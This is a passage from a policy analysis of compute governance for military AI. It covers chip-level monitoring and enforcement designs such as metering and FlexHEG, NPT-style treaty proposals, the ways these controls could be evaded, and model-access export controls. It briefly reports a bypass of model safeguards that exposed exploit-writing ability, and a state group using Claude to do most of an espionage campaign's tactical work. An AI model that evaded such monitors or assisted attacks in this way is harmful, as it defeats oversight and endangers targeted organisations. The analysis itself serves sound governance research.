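Some proposals would monitor the computation itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table covers the five it lists for monitoring. The last column follows from what each mechanism measures and is not taken from Ansari.

| Mechanism | What it shows | Readiness | Can it separate military from civilian work? |
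|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and technical records | Chip-hours, chip types and network use | Available now | Only through the customer's name |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Available now in cooperative data centres | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents chips, and for what stated purpose | Near term | Only if the answers are true |
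| Power monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Available now for rough detection | No |
| Metering on the chip | How much computation the chip has done | Needs research and development | No |

Workload classification programs, which look at power use, network traffic and chip activity, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But they may still produce many false alarms when the jobs of interest are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and a program correctly classifies 95% of both training runs and other jobs, it flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested such programs against users who try to hide what they are doing. Even correctly identifying a training run doesn't show whether the model is for military use. A translation model, for example, might be used on menus or intercepted calls.

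Metering would require new circuits. One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block checks for a valid licence and counts down an allowance of computation. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary.

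The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a second chip, the guarantee processor, beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure designed to detect or resist tampering. The guarantee processor watches the instructions and data that pass in and out. In *Part III* of their report on the design, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish two uses for it:

- Verification means that the processor produces signed statements about what the accelerator has done, such as how much computation went into a training run. The owner can share a statement without revealing the model or the data. Other governments would still have to punish a violation by other means, such as sanctions.
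- Enforcement means that the accelerator refuses work that its rules forbid. It might stop unless a trusted body renews its operating licence, run only approved models, or block large training runs without authorisation.

Governments could change the rules later, but the processor would accept an update only if all or most of the participating states had signed it cryptographically.

FlexHEG exists only as a design. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop metering and similar mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. A programme that started in early 2027 would therefore finish between 2032 and 2035. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

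Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that "maliciousness" is not a property of a computation, because it usually depends on what someone does with the result. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its systems or help an attacker break into them. They think a chip could hardly detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone "whether it is dropping packages or bombs".

One proposal is to put guarantee processors in systems already known to be military. A government could then show a rival that its drones require a human decision before an attack, or that a military data centre is not training a model above an agreed size. The data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks, with only a short signed statement leaving it. Chips would not have to detect whether they were being used for war, but governments would have to allow the processors into their weapons. The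 proposal also leaves open how to express a law of war as a rule that a chip can check, and how to keep a limit in force once fighting starts.

### A treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation

Belfield proposes a treaty based on access to chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check how each country regulates the training of leading models. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without approved regulation could not import advanced chips. Existing US export controls would be the starting point, and access to chips would give countries a reason to join.

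He argues that the chip supply chain is better suited to such a treaty than the nuclear supply chain. Each type of equipment that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

The comparison with nuclear controls is weaker for inspections. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, and power stations mostly use fuel enriched to around 5%, far below the level used in weapons. An H200 has no physical property that makes it more suitable for military use than for civilian use. Inspectors could count chips and perhaps measure how much computation they do, but they would need other evidence to establish the computation's purpose.

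Most of these treaty proposals are meant to prevent dangerously capable AI systems, whoever trains them. Barnett's plan, for example, would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. But governments could still run existing models, so an army could keep its language models and drones. It would mainly lose the chance to train much better models. Barnett would extend monitoring to small groups of chips only if someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, and he thinks monitoring them might be prohibitively difficult.

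A treaty could also limit the total number of accelerators in each country, so that nobody would have to tell military chips from civilian ones. Aarne and Petrie include such a cap among their ideas for preserving the balance of power between states, and note that it would need only good tracking of chip production, not guarantee processors. However, the leading country would have to give up a large economic advantage, and each government could still decide how many of its permitted chips went to its military.

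### Objections and replies

Every control mechanism built into a chip risks losing the trust of foreign buyers. If an American company or agency can locate a chip or refuse to renew its licence, a foreign buyer may fear losing the use of it in an unrelated dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

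Aarne and Petrie accept that governments would suspect hidden weaknesses, and mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest open designs that experts from all sides can examine, or two guarantee processors from rival blocs that must agree before the chip carries on. They hope the second processor would add only about five percentage points to the overhead. These answers are more useful for a treaty negotiated by the main powers than for a law that one country imposes on its exports.

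Any limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms become more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After three years, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 at the low rate (100,000 ÷ 3³) and a single chip at the high rate. Barnett would restrict some AI research to slow this down, though he expects the restrictions to be hard to verify. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limits regularly, using tests of what newer models can do with less computation. Belfield concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if more computation stopped producing better models.

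Chips still matter to military competition as algorithms become more efficient, because both sides can use a better algorithm and the side with more chips can still train the better model. But a given ability, such as finding flaws in old software, takes fewer chips each year, so smaller users can gain it.

Domestic production would also weaken controls that depend on imports. The United States can't require Huawei to put a guarantee processor in its accelerators. Aarne and Petrie reply that a treaty would ideally include every state that can make such chips. A country could leave the treaty and produce unrestricted chips, but this would take time and give others a chance to react. Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Tracking new production helps less as time passes, because Nvidia alone makes millions of accelerators a year without a guarantee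 processor.

Armed forces may also claim exemptions. Barnett warns that states may have large numbers of AI chips in secret military data centres and refuse to include them in an agreement. He suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the chips' economic use. Aarne and Petrie rely on signed statements that reveal very little, and on intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites. Military exemptions would defeat an agreement meant to control military AI because they would exclude the sites it most needed to cover, though an agreement about the safety of civilian AI might survive some of them.

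### From chips to models

Governments have started to control AI models and remote access as well as chips. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have applied to the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The November 2026 rule covers large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

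The clearest example is an order to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with stricter safeguards.

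Legal commentators said this was the first time officials had enforced export controls against access to a running model. These controls took effect much faster than chip controls do, because a company can disable a model it hosts within hours, while a chip it has delivered may run for years.

Companies that host models can also see more of what customers do with them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and had it do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because Claude ran on a service the company controlled. Limits on chip exports to China would not have prevented the campaign, because the group relied on access to an American company's model.

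That visibility ends when a developer publishes a model's parameters. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tried the open model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A military unit with a few servers could run such a model privately, and Barnett notes that nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up by 2000, partly because the software was easy to copy.

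Model controls may also drive allies away. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated restrictions to push countries towards other suppliers, including Chinese companies that publish their models. They add that China could stop those releases too.

A licence requirement for foreigners still lets the producing country's own armed forces use the model. It also has little effect on drones, because their small recognition models run on the module itself, where no company can switch them off.
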